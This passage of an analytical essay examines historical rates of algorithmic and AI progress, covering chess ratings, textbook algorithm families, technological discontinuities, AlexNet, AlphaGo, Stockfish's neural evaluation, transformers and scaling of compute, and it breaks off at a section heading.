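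Grace also concluded that improvements tend to be incremental and form a fairly smooth curve "on the scale of years". Her best evidence is from chess, Go and factoring, but computers were getting faster at a regular pace, which would smooth the curve of any program run on them. Progress looks less steady in the tests that held hardware fixed or nearly fixed. Some versions of CPLEX brought more than five times as much progress as others. The time that SAT solvers needed fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. The organisers changed the machines in 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the difference. Regular hardware improvement may therefore explain much of the steadiness in chess, Go and factoring.

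### Computer chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays chess programs against one another on standard machines and calculates their Elo ratings from thousands of games. Between 1985 and 2007, the rating of its top program at the end of each year rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 points a year. L. Stephen Coles had earlier estimated a rise of about 40 points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s.

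The leading SSDF rating jumped in 2008. SSDF had just replaced its old single-core machines with faster four-core ones, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Constantin's 2017 survey attributes the jump to better hardware, but Grace concluded that the program and the machines both contributed, because two other rating lists also recorded large jumps that year without changing their hardware.

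SSDF later tested Deep Rybka 3 on an old machine too, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives these ratings:

| Program | Machine | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | Old | 2925 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | Old | 3066 |
| Deep Rybka 3 | New | 3227 |

The new program added 141 points and the new machine added 161, so each accounted for about half of the jump. The split is approximate because Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the old machine, and its rating there had a margin of error of about 50 points. That margin is too small for hardware alone to explain the jump. At the usual 50 points a year, the new program was worth almost three years of progress.

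The leading SSDF rating was flat for the next few years. Grace found in 2013 that it had fallen about as often as it had risen since the jump. Progress later resumed, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Lc0, an engine built around a neural network, became the first program above 3600 on the list. Its rating of 3610 was provisional, based on 297 games. Hardware had improved again by then, and one version of another engine, Arasan, scored 3439 on the type of machine introduced in 2008 and 3524 on a newer one.

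Whether chess progress has slowed depends on the starting date. From Deep Rybka 3, rated 3238 in September 2008, to Lc0, the record rose by only 25 points a year, half the earlier pace. But ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) gives the leading rating in January 2003 as 2755, and from there to Lc0 the average is 42 points a year. The record jumped above its trend in 2008, and slower growth afterwards brought it back towards that trend. A straight line therefore describes chess progress well over twenty years, but not over periods as short as five.

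According to the Chess Programming Wiki, SSDF has lowered all its ratings at once several times, including by about 70 points in 1989 and by 100 in 2000, when it judged the top ratings too high compared with those of humans. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so a cut like this doesn't affect comparisons within one list. But in a series built from each year's top rating, a 100-point cut cancels two years of progress.

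The familiar graphs of computer chess also share a source, the SSDF ratings. Grace plotted Wikipedia's list of SSDF leaders, and AI Impacts used the same list without verifying it. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) covers 1985 to 2023, but its figures up to 2019 were copied by hand from a Chess.com video based on SSDF ratings. Agreement between these graphs therefore adds little evidence that ratings rose linearly.

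### Algorithms from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, tried to cover algorithms more systematically than Grace, who took whatever records she could find. They chose eleven areas of computer science that leading universities teach and, where one existed, took a textbook for each area from each decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57. Any problem that a textbook treated as important, and that at least one research paper had addressed, became an "algorithm family". One family, sorting a list by comparing its items, contains 18 algorithms. They found 113 families and traced their histories through more than 1,137 research papers.

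They did not time any programs. Instead, they looked at how the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case grows with the size of its input, *n*. An algorithm that needs about *n*² steps takes a million steps for an input of 1,000 items, while one that needs about *n* steps takes a thousand. If a new algorithm replaces an old one after *t* years, the average yearly improvement is

(old steps / new steps)^(1/*t*) − 1.

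Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In most of this faster group, the first algorithm needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with *n*, until someone found a method whose steps grew only as a power of *n*. Knuth found such a method in 1971 for arranging data in the most efficient search tree, and Hu and Tucker found a still faster one the same year.

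The results for the families between these extremes depend heavily on problem size:

| Size of input | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

All three rows describe the same discoveries. Replacing *n*² steps with *n* makes a program a thousand times faster on a thousand items and a billion times faster on a billion. At about a trillion items, the median family improved faster than hardware. The rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the problem, even for algorithms with precise mathematical definitions.

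The individual histories are also uneven. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms, unlike hardware, improve in large, infrequent steps. One example is the maximum subarray problem, where the task is to find the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The first solution, in 1977, needed about *n*³ steps for a list of *n* numbers. By 1982, a series of improvements had reduced this to about *n*. Nobody has reduced it further, because any method has to read all *n* numbers. For a list of 1,000 numbers, this is a millionfold speedup. It averages 37% a year from 1977 to 2021, but all of it came in the first five years.

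"Little or no improvement" also covers several situations. Some algorithms may already be as fast as mathematics allows, and researchers may have neglected others. Some problems still take too long to solve even though their algorithms have improved. For example, replacing a method that needs 2^(2*n*) steps with one that needs 2^*n* greatly reduces the number of steps, but neither could finish on a billion items, so Sherry and Thompson count the improvement as zero.

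Sherry and Thompson's method also ignores improvements that don't affect the worst case. A SAT solver can become much faster on the formulas that engineers actually use while its worst case stays exponential, and their method would not count this as progress. This helps explain why Grace found gradual progress where Sherry and Thompson found long pauses and sudden steps. A working program combines many parts, and small gains in different parts can add up to a fairly smooth curve even when the theory behind each part rarely advances.

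### Jumps and plateaus in other technologies

AI Impacts looked beyond computing, to find out how often technologies suddenly leap ahead of their past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project kept updating until 2020, measures the size of a leap in years:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend and large if it is at least a hundred years ahead. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result could not plausibly belong to it.

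AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) reports ten events that produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one measure, and 53 others that produced smaller or less robust ones. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far bigger than any before it.

These results depend on which curve the researchers extend, usually a straight line or an exponential. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But ship sizes also fit a hyperbolic curve, on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Using the hyperbolic curve also removes every discontinuity of more than ten years from the warship record.

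The project examined two cases from AI, chess ratings and the 2012 ImageNet win by the neural network AlexNet, and found no ten-year discontinuity in either. For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* assumes a linear trend in Elo and finds that the 2008 jump was worth four years of progress. But a ten-year threshold is a very lenient test of smoothness. At 50 points a year, a program released one year after the last record would have to gain 550 points to be ten years early, which would make it about a 24 to 1 favorite over the previous champion. Chess ratings could have risen in a series of 300-point jumps without any of them counting as a ten-year discontinuity.

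AI Impacts (2019) gathered around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, many from members of the public, and then looked for data. Of the 38 trends the researchers investigated, 20 had a discontinuity of at least ten years and 12 had a large, robust one. They regard these proportions as something like an upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, by contrast, looks at 50 technologies that its author expected to be roughly a random selection, and puts the share with a big discontinuity between 8% and 24%. Even in the trends that AI Impacts chose for their likely jumps, the large, robust discontinuities accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

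Stagnation also seems to be common. Jeffrey Heninger's *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023) divides eleven long records, from tractor efficiency to bridge spans, into 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. Heninger identified these periods by eye rather than with a statistical test. The page is also a collection of examples, so it cannot show how often a typical technology stalls.

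Extrapolating a trend can fail badly. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. A forecaster who extended that trend in 1976 would have expected about twelve more orders of magnitude over the next 19 years, but the maximum did not increase. Heninger suggests several reasons why progress stops, including physical limits, wars and changes in prices. He also suggests that engineers may exhaust one basic design, so that progress resumes only when someone introduces another.

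### How selection affects the picture

SAT solving shows how much the choice of examples can matter, because Grace had both contest results and a collection of problems put together afterwards. João Marques-Silva, a researcher in the field, had assembled the collection to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. The contest results showed an average improvement of 19% a year, but two of his problems followed very different patterns. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000 times. Over the next five years, solving it became only eleven times faster. None of the solvers he listed could solve the other problem, c6288, within time limits of up to 3,000 seconds.

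In 2010 the American president's council of science advisers generalised from such examples, writing that in many areas the gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson point out that the council's evidence came only from linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson found that fewer than half of the algorithm families improved faster than hardware, even for inputs of a billion items.

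Selecting tasks with long records, unlike selecting impressive ones, makes gradual progress look more typical than it is. A task can have a forty-year record of gradual improvement only if early programs could already do some of it and later programs still had room to improve. Maximum subarray has no such record because researchers finished it in five years, and c6288 has none because nobody could make a start on it. A collection of long records therefore leaves out many tasks that people solved quickly or made no progress on, which are two of the most obvious ways for progress not to be linear. Progress over a long record need not be linear either, since chess programs could have reached their present level in a few large jumps.

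Chess is less likely than other examples to have been picked because progress on it went well. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon proposed it as a test of machine intelligence around 1950, long before anyone knew how the ratings would develop, and Grace recommends giving more weight to problems that researchers singled out early. But its long record of linear rating gains is only one case, and chess is unusual in having a precise rating scale and plenty of opponents.

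Sherry and Thompson come closer to a fair sample because they drew on textbooks, which cover problems that matter to the field whether or not anyone has improved the solutions. Their finding that nearly half of the families hardly improved helps correct the bias in a collection of successes. That share can't be applied to AI tasks in general, because they included only problems with exact solutions that an algorithm is guaranteed to find, which excludes chess, translation and recognizing objects in photographs.

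## What deep learning changed, and where

Researchers now handle image recognition, speech transcription and many games with deep learning, which trains a network of simple computing units stacked in many layers. In an image classifier, the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes and whole objects. The network learns these steps from examples instead of having them written by hand. Training starts with random connections between the units and adjusts them, batch by batch, to reduce the network's errors. A new method like this can change a trend in three ways. It can cause a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. It can increase the rate of progress. Or it can let progress continue past the level at which the old method would have stalled.

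These effects are hard to tell apart early on. In the year the method arrives, a jump and a steeper slope look the same on a graph. A higher ceiling may not show in the record for a while, because a method that will eventually perform better can start out well behind one that people have refined for decades.

### Constantin's survey of 2017

Constantin wrote her survey in early 2017, about five years after deep learning's first big successes. For each task, she asked whether performance had risen above its earlier trend once researchers began using deep networks.

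| Task | Evidence by early 2017 | Effect of deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Sharp fall in ImageNet errors in 2012 | Jump |
| Speech recognition | Sharp fall in errors in 2011 | Jump |
| Chess | Deep learning engine at the level of late-1990s programs | No gain over trend |
| Go | AlphaGo far ahead, but on much more hardware | No clear gain over trend |
| Language tasks | Steady progress, often led by older methods | No gain over trend |
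| Translation | Automatic scores and human judges disagreed | Unclear |
| Arcade games | Above human level on many games | Unclear, as she had no earlier record |

Speech recognition improved quickly until error rates for conversation began to level off well above 10%. In 2011, researchers combined deep networks with the statistical models they already used for speech, and errors fell abruptly. By 2016, a Microsoft system got 6.3% of words wrong on a standard set of telephone conversations. That is far below the plateau that Roger Moore described in Grace's report, so deep learning seems to have raised the limit on accuracy as well as causing a sudden improvement.

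In the language tasks, by contrast, deep learning had not brought a sharp advance. Programs had improved roughly linearly at analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, until they did about as well as the average applicant. None of these programs used deep learning. In question answering, where a program picks the sentence that answers a question, the one jump came around 2006. Researchers first applied neural networks to the task in 2014, and the results were not sharply better than the best of 2013. In paraphrase identification, where a program decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, the best result came from matrix factorization, an older technique that compresses a large table of numbers into smaller ones.

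For translation, Constantin used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how far a program's wording overlaps with a human translation. Between 2008 and 2012, the best score in one contest fell from 0.48 to about 0.4 for Arabic to English and rose from 0.30 to 0.32 for Chinese to English. Google's 2016 neural system scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German, within the range of older systems on other tests. Yet human judges rated its translations 60 to 87% better than those of the system it replaced. The human ratings were the better evidence because BLEU scores from different languages and test sets are not comparable, but she reasonably left the question open.

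Her speculative explanation was that deep learning suited sensory data, such as images and sound, rather than symbols. She thought the networks resembled the parts of the brain that process sensory information, and that tasks involving concepts and principles might need something else.

### The size of AlexNet's jump

The jump in image recognition came from AlexNet, a deep network built at the University of Toronto. Every entry in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 mislabelled at least 25% of the photographs, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years of earlier progress. The answer depends on the metric:

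| Metric | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 1 / error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

In the first row, AlexNet made 3.9 years of progress at the old pace in one year, so it arrived about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts thinks the other two metrics are more likely to follow a straight line, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

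All three answers depend on a single year of progress, from 2010 to 2011, to estimate how fast image recognition had been improving. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27.2% of images instead of 25.8%, the earlier pace would have been only one percentage point a year, and AlexNet would have been ten years ahead of trend on the first metric, enough for AI Impacts to call it a discontinuity. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled 22.3%, AlexNet would have been exactly on trend. AI Impacts accepts that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous".

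It is clearer that AlexNet's lead in 2012 came from its method. Its rivals labelled the same photographs, and none had an error rate below 25%. Extra training data made little difference by comparison. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, AlexNet's error rate fell only from 16.4% to 15.3% when the Toronto team added pictures from a larger collection.

The results after 2012 also suggest that AlexNet was more the start of faster progress than a one-time jump. On a logarithmic scale, the winners of the next three contests improved by slightly more per year, on average, than AlexNet had. After a one-time jump, progress would have returned to its old pace. The faster progress lasted until about 2015, when ResNet became the first winner to make fewer errors than a trained person. The organisers retired the classification track after the 2017 contest, according to *Introduction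 to Computer Vision*.

### AlphaGo and the case for a sudden leap

Go is harder for a computer to search than chess. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and rules for judging who is ahead are difficult to write. The strongest programs before 2015 used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often.

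*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep networks to this search. A policy network proposes likely moves, so the program can ignore most others. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from expert games on an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A value network estimates the winner from the position alone. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo's networks played against themselves.

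Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, although he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was at least a decade away, and Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, made a similar claim ten years later in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026).

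AlphaGo came about a decade earlier than some experts expected, but it was less far ahead of the trend in Go programs. In DeepMind's tournament, the single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2890, and its strongest rival, Crazy Stone, had 1929. About 230 points correspond to one amateur rank, so the gap was about four ranks. Four handicap stones raised Crazy Stone's effective rating by about 600 points, which suggests a gap nearer five stones. Go programs had been gaining about one stone a year in Grace's data, so the single-machine version was roughly four or five years ahead of the trend, and the many-machine version, rated 3140, was five or six. This conversion is rough, but it puts AlphaGo's lead in the same range as AlexNet's and well short of ten years.

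### Brundage's case on hardware, data and effort

The day before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that even this comparison exaggerates the advance. He called AlphaGo's earlier win impressive, but thought people should adjust for what went into it before deciding how sudden it was.

Hardware is his main example. DeepMind had tested the same program on different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run neural networks quickly:

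| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by almost a thousand points, from amateur to professional level. Crazy Stone used 32 ordinary processors and no GPUs, so Brundage thinks comparing it with the largest version of AlphaGo mixes up two states of the art, one for small teams with modest machines and another for a large company with a cluster. He makes the same point about effort and data. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games, which might have been essential.

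Brundage also denies that the timing was so surprising. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Nobody had surveyed experts rigorously, so the well-known estimate of a decade came from the pessimists journalists happened to quote.

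The hardware argument is weaker than it looks from the table. More than half of the thousand points came from adding a second GPU, and going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278. Even with one GPU, AlphaGo was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which implies winning about four games in five, and it had two seconds per move while Crazy Stone had five. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on a single machine with parts removed. Its rating was 2890 with both deep networks and 1457 with neither. The version with neither is not a fair stand-in for a well-tuned conventional program, since Crazy Stone was rated 1929. But the GPUs were useful only because AlphaGo had networks to run on them, so the gain from hardware was partly a gain from the method. Nobody ran Crazy Stone on a cluster like DeepMind's, which is the test Brundage wanted.

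Some of his other evidence also points to deep learning. He notes that rival programs were already catching up before AlphaGo's win. Facebook's program had climbed two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached an even higher rank. This makes AlphaGo look less exceptional, but both programs owed their progress to neural networks.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned entirely from games against itself. Goodhill (2017) reports that it beat its predecessor 100–0 after three days of training and with less computing power. The human games had probably helped DeepMind reach that level of play sooner, but they were not necessary for it.

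Part of this dispute comes from people measuring different things. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, as arguing that AlphaGo contained very little new technique and yet "broke trends on Go performance". He means the strength of the best program each year, regardless of the resources used to build it, while Brundage means strength for a given amount of hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo can be a large jump on the first measure and a smaller one on the second. The first measure matters to someone who wants to predict when a program will beat the champion. Adjusting for inputs would have helped that person only if they could have foreseen that DeepMind would spend so much.

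Constantin agreed with Brundage about Go, but she did not make the same adjustment for hardware in image recognition. AlexNet also ran on GPUs, and she counted it as a jump without subtracting their contribution. She admitted that the gains in images and speech might not exceed what the extra processing power would explain. If she had adjusted for hardware in both cases, the contrast between Go and image recognition would have been much weaker.

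AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman Go play to 2017, after programs had improved from beginner level for more than thirty years.

### Neural networks in chess engines

The chess judgement was based on one program, Giraffe, which Matthew Lai wrote at Imperial College London in 2015. Giraffe learned to evaluate positions with a deep network and had a rating of 2412, hundreds of points below the leading engines. Constantin thought it quite possible that deep-learning engines would improve with more work.

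In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, won a match against Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional engines. AlphaZero ran on specialised chips, which complicated the comparison. Conventional engines also remained competitive. In January 2020, the Stockfish team released version 11 and reported that their engine had recently beaten a neural network engine in a major match.

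Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts and tuned by hand. Its developers then added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The network runs efficiently on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained 93 and 89 Elo points over the old formula in two large tests. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that Stockfish 12, the first release to include the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11.

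Faster machines cannot explain this gain. The new version played better even though it examined only half as many positions per second (Copeland, *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*). Larry Kaufman, who worked on a rival engine, guessed in the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that the old version would need three to four times its speed to keep up.

The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive Stockfish versions on the same type of processor, so its ratings can show how the trend changed. The table compares the yearly gains from version 8 to version 11 with those from version 12 to version 18 (January 2026).

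| Starting time per player | Yearly gain before | Jump at version 12 | Yearly gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 42 |
| 1 minute | 32 | 105 | 26 |
| 2.4 minutes | 41 | 90 | 25 |

In chess, neural evaluation produced a jump in ratings but no lasting increase in the rate of progress. By AI Impacts' formula, version 12 was about two to four years ahead of its trend, similar to the jump in chess ratings in 2008. Progress was faster than average just after the change, with more than half of the later gain coming in the first fourteen months, while the developers were still learning to train the networks. For version 14, for example, they trained the network on billions of positions evaluated by another engine's much larger one. Some of the slowdown since then may come from the metric, because top engines draw more of their games at longer time limits, which leaves less room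 for a better engine to show its advantage.

Averaging across the change would hide this pattern. When the Stockfish team announced version 14 in 2021, it reported an average gain of about 80 points a year since 2016. That figure combines several years of ordinary progress with a one-time jump. From version 14 to version 18, the index shows gains of only 15 to 31 points a year.

Neural evaluation is now standard in chess engines. Stockfish, which Constantin's chess graph would have placed on the conventional side, relies on deep learning both to evaluate positions and to label its training data. Its developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 points over version 18 with a revised network. The evaluations in its training data all come from a network like that of Lc0, the engine that led the Swedish rating list in 2023.

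### The reversal in language

Constantin was more completely wrong about language. In June 2017, a few months after her survey, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that can process each word using information directly from every other word in a passage. It scored 28.4 BLEU points (0.284 on her scale) translating from English to German, compared with 26.3 for Google's neural system the previous year. That was a small gain on this metric, and neural networks had already displaced the older statistical methods in translation.

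The larger change came when researchers trained transformers on huge amounts of ordinary text before training them on particular tasks. In October 2018, Google's BERT, which had learned by filling in missing words, scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of nine tests of language understanding. That was 7.7 points above the previous best. By mid-2019, the best systems had passed GLUE's estimate of human performance, and researchers needed harder tests.

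GLUE dates from 2018 and has no results from before deep learning, so it cannot show how many years of progress this represented. SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, gives a better comparison. Logistic regression, a conventional statistical method, scored 51 out of 100 on it in 2016. BERT scored 93 two years later, slightly above the human score. The best neural systems were near 80 by the end of 2016, so much of the improvement had happened before Constantin published. The tables she used listed older tests, on which few people had tried the newest networks.

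The transformer also developed in steps. It combined several ideas, and the central one, attention, had already improved translation three years earlier. So parts of the method that would transform language tasks were in use while most of her trend lines showed no effect from deep learning. By 2026, transformers were the basis of general language models such as the Claude and GPT series, which people test on long office tasks and unfamiliar puzzles instead of on matching paraphrases.

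### What the first five years could show

Constantin's positive findings held up. Deep learning kept its lead in image and speech recognition, and it also went on to succeed in translation and arcade games, where her findings had been unclear. Her negative finding on chess failed in less than a year, and the one on language in less than two. Her guess about sensory data also failed, because text, which is made of symbols, became deep learning's most important material.

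This asymmetry exists because one success is enough to show that a method can work on a task, while a failure shows only that a particular attempt fell short. Giraffe was a single attempt at chess, and it competed with engines that programmers had been tuning for decades. Its rating was good evidence of how well neural networks played chess in 2015, but weak evidence of how well they could eventually play. A graph of the best results makes it easy to mistake an early failure for a limit of the method, because a new method doesn't appear on the graph until it beats the old one.

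Constantin's statement that deep learning had not yet proven itself better than the trend in these areas was mostly a fair description of her data. It was misleading only if read as a limit on what the method could do. To judge whether there was such a limit, a reader would have needed to know how many serious attempts people had made and whether the new programs, though still behind, were improving faster than the old ones.

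People study deep learning because it spread so far, but some successful methods spread to fewer tasks. Monte Carlo tree search was the previous breakthrough in Go, and Silver and colleagues credit it with advances in planning, scheduling and other games, but it brought no comparable change to image recognition or speech.

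## Steady gains from fast-growing inputs

Some of AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs came from its hardware, and many other AI records have risen while developers used more and more computing power. A graph of scores against time doesn't show how much computing power grew.

### How exponential growth becomes a straight line

Suppose a system's error rate follows a power law in its training compute *C*:

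error = *a* × *C*^(−α),

where *a* and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives ln(error) = ln *a* − α ln *C*. Now suppose that compute starts at *C*₀ and multiplies by *g* every year, so that after *t* years ln *C* = ln *C*₀ + *t* ln *g*. Substituting this into the first equation gives

ln(error) = (ln *a* − α ln *C*₀) − (α ln *g*)*t*.

The first bracket is a constant, so the logarithm of the error falls linearly, by α ln *g* every year. The slope depends on both how much compute helps (α) and how fast compute grows (*g*), and a graph of error against time shows only their combined effect.

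If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. A developer whose compute grows fivefold every year would halve the error in just under nine years, cutting it by a steady 8% a year.

The same goes for a rating that gains a fixed *k* points with every doubling of compute. If compute doubles every *d* years, the rating after *t* years is

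*R* = *R*₀ + (*k*/*d*)*t*.

A program that gains 70 points per doubling, and whose compute doubles every two years, improves by 35 points a year.

### Computing power in five fields

Those last figures are close to the real ones for chess. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and found that, in each one, roughly equal gains required equal multiples of computing power.

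| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Yearly growth in computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 51% | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| Oil drilling at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 85% |

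Chess and Go show how growth in inputs can make progress faster in one task than in another. Go programs improved by 84 Elo points a year and chess programs by 38, but a tenfold increase in computing power brought almost the same gain in both. The difference arose because computing power grew about twice as fast in Go, measured in factors of ten. The comparison is approximate because the Go ratings come from converting amateur and professional ranks into Elo, and the data on computing power for Go begin only in 1990.

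Weather forecasts have improved modestly with enormous growth in computing power. The US weather agency NOAA reduced the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Based on its average growth rate, the agency's computing power increased about a hundred-million-fold over those 45 years.

The other two results are less reliable. The protein folding estimate uses only five models, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported enough about their computing. For oil, they had data they trusted from only one company, BP. They also had to account for the easy wells running out, which lowered BP's success rate by about 14 points a year for a given amount of computing. Growth in BP's computing power would have added about 10 points a year, so if both estimates are right, its success rate would have fallen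 slightly even as its computing power grew exponentially.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49 to 94% of the improvement in these fields. The upper part of that range is probably too high, because the percentages measure how closely performance tracks computing power. When algorithms improved at the same time as computing power, the method attributes their contribution to computing power too. Engineers can test the effect of computing directly, as when NOAA runs a one-hour forecast calculation for two hours to see whether the result improves. Such experiments show that more computing helps, but they don't establish how much of the historical gain came from it.

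The same study's history of chess includes evidence that algorithms played a larger role. It cites an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. Grace credited algorithms with a third to a half of the gains in the domains she studied.

How sharply the returns diminish also depends on the metric. The 242 Elo points gained from ten times the computing power multiply a chess program's odds of winning by about four, so its odds grow as roughly the 0.6th power of its computing power. That is still less than proportional, but it looks much better than "linear gains from exponential inputs". Thompson and colleagues also estimate a power of 0.05 for the chess rating itself, compared with 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. The chess figure means little,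 because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the power without changing the result of any game.

### The cost of reducing errors

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, did the same for neural networks. They gathered 1,527 papers on tasks from image classification to speech recognition, although most did not report how much compute they used. They defined performance as 1/error, modeled compute as proportional to a power of performance, and estimated the exponent, which is 1/α in the equation above.

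Statistical theory suggests that error falls at best in inverse proportion to about the fourth root of compute. For a wide class of problems, error falls at best in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. A very flexible network also needs parameters (adjustable numbers) in proportion to *n*, and training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, or *n*². Halving the error therefore takes at least about 16 times as much compute.

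Real networks did far worse. Across 80 ImageNet models, compute rose as about the 12th power of performance, so halving the remaining error took more than 5,000 times as much compute (range 1,500 to 17,500). For other tasks, Thompson and colleagues had to estimate compute from the hardware and training time. The table uses that method for every task and converts their exponents into more familiar terms.

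| Task | Estimated power | Cut in error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10.5 | 20% | 1,400 times |
| Image classification | 10.8 | 19% | 1,800 times |
| Object detection | 16.0 | 13% | 66,000 times |
| Finding names in text | 37.2 | 6% | 160 billion times |

If compute grew equally fast on all four tasks, the error on the first would fall more than three times as fast as the error on the last, on a logarithmic scale. The estimate in the last row is very uncertain because it is based on only twelve models, and the power could be anywhere from 20 to 200. Some of the difference may also come from mislabelled test examples, which leave errors that no amount of compute can remove.

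Small changes in the estimated power greatly change the compute needed. The first version of the study, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), covered 1,058 papers and found a power of 9 for ImageNet, which implies that halving the error takes about 500 times the compute instead of 5,000. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to their later analysis, to account for better algorithms, the estimate rose from about 12 to 15.5. Three years of algorithmic improvement had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, and the estimate of 12 was lower because it included some of that improvement as an effect of compute.

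Performance can improve much faster with compute within a single family of models than across the field as a whole. For the NASNet family, compute rose as only the 5.3rd power of performance. Extending that trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models predicts an error of 6.85%, over two percentage points lower than any real system had achieved. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the trend is steep because the small versions performed badly, and that it is weak evidence of how well larger ones would do.

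Thompson and colleagues also tried a curve in which compute grows exponentially with performance, and it fitted the data about as well as the power law. Beyond the data, the two curves soon diverge. Cutting the ImageNet error from 9% to 5% would take about 10^26 calculations on the power law and 10^30 on the exponential. Reaching 1% would take 10^33 on the power law and 10^92 on the exponential. They did not expect anyone to pay for either, and argued that further progress would need much more efficient methods.

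### How fast training compute is growing

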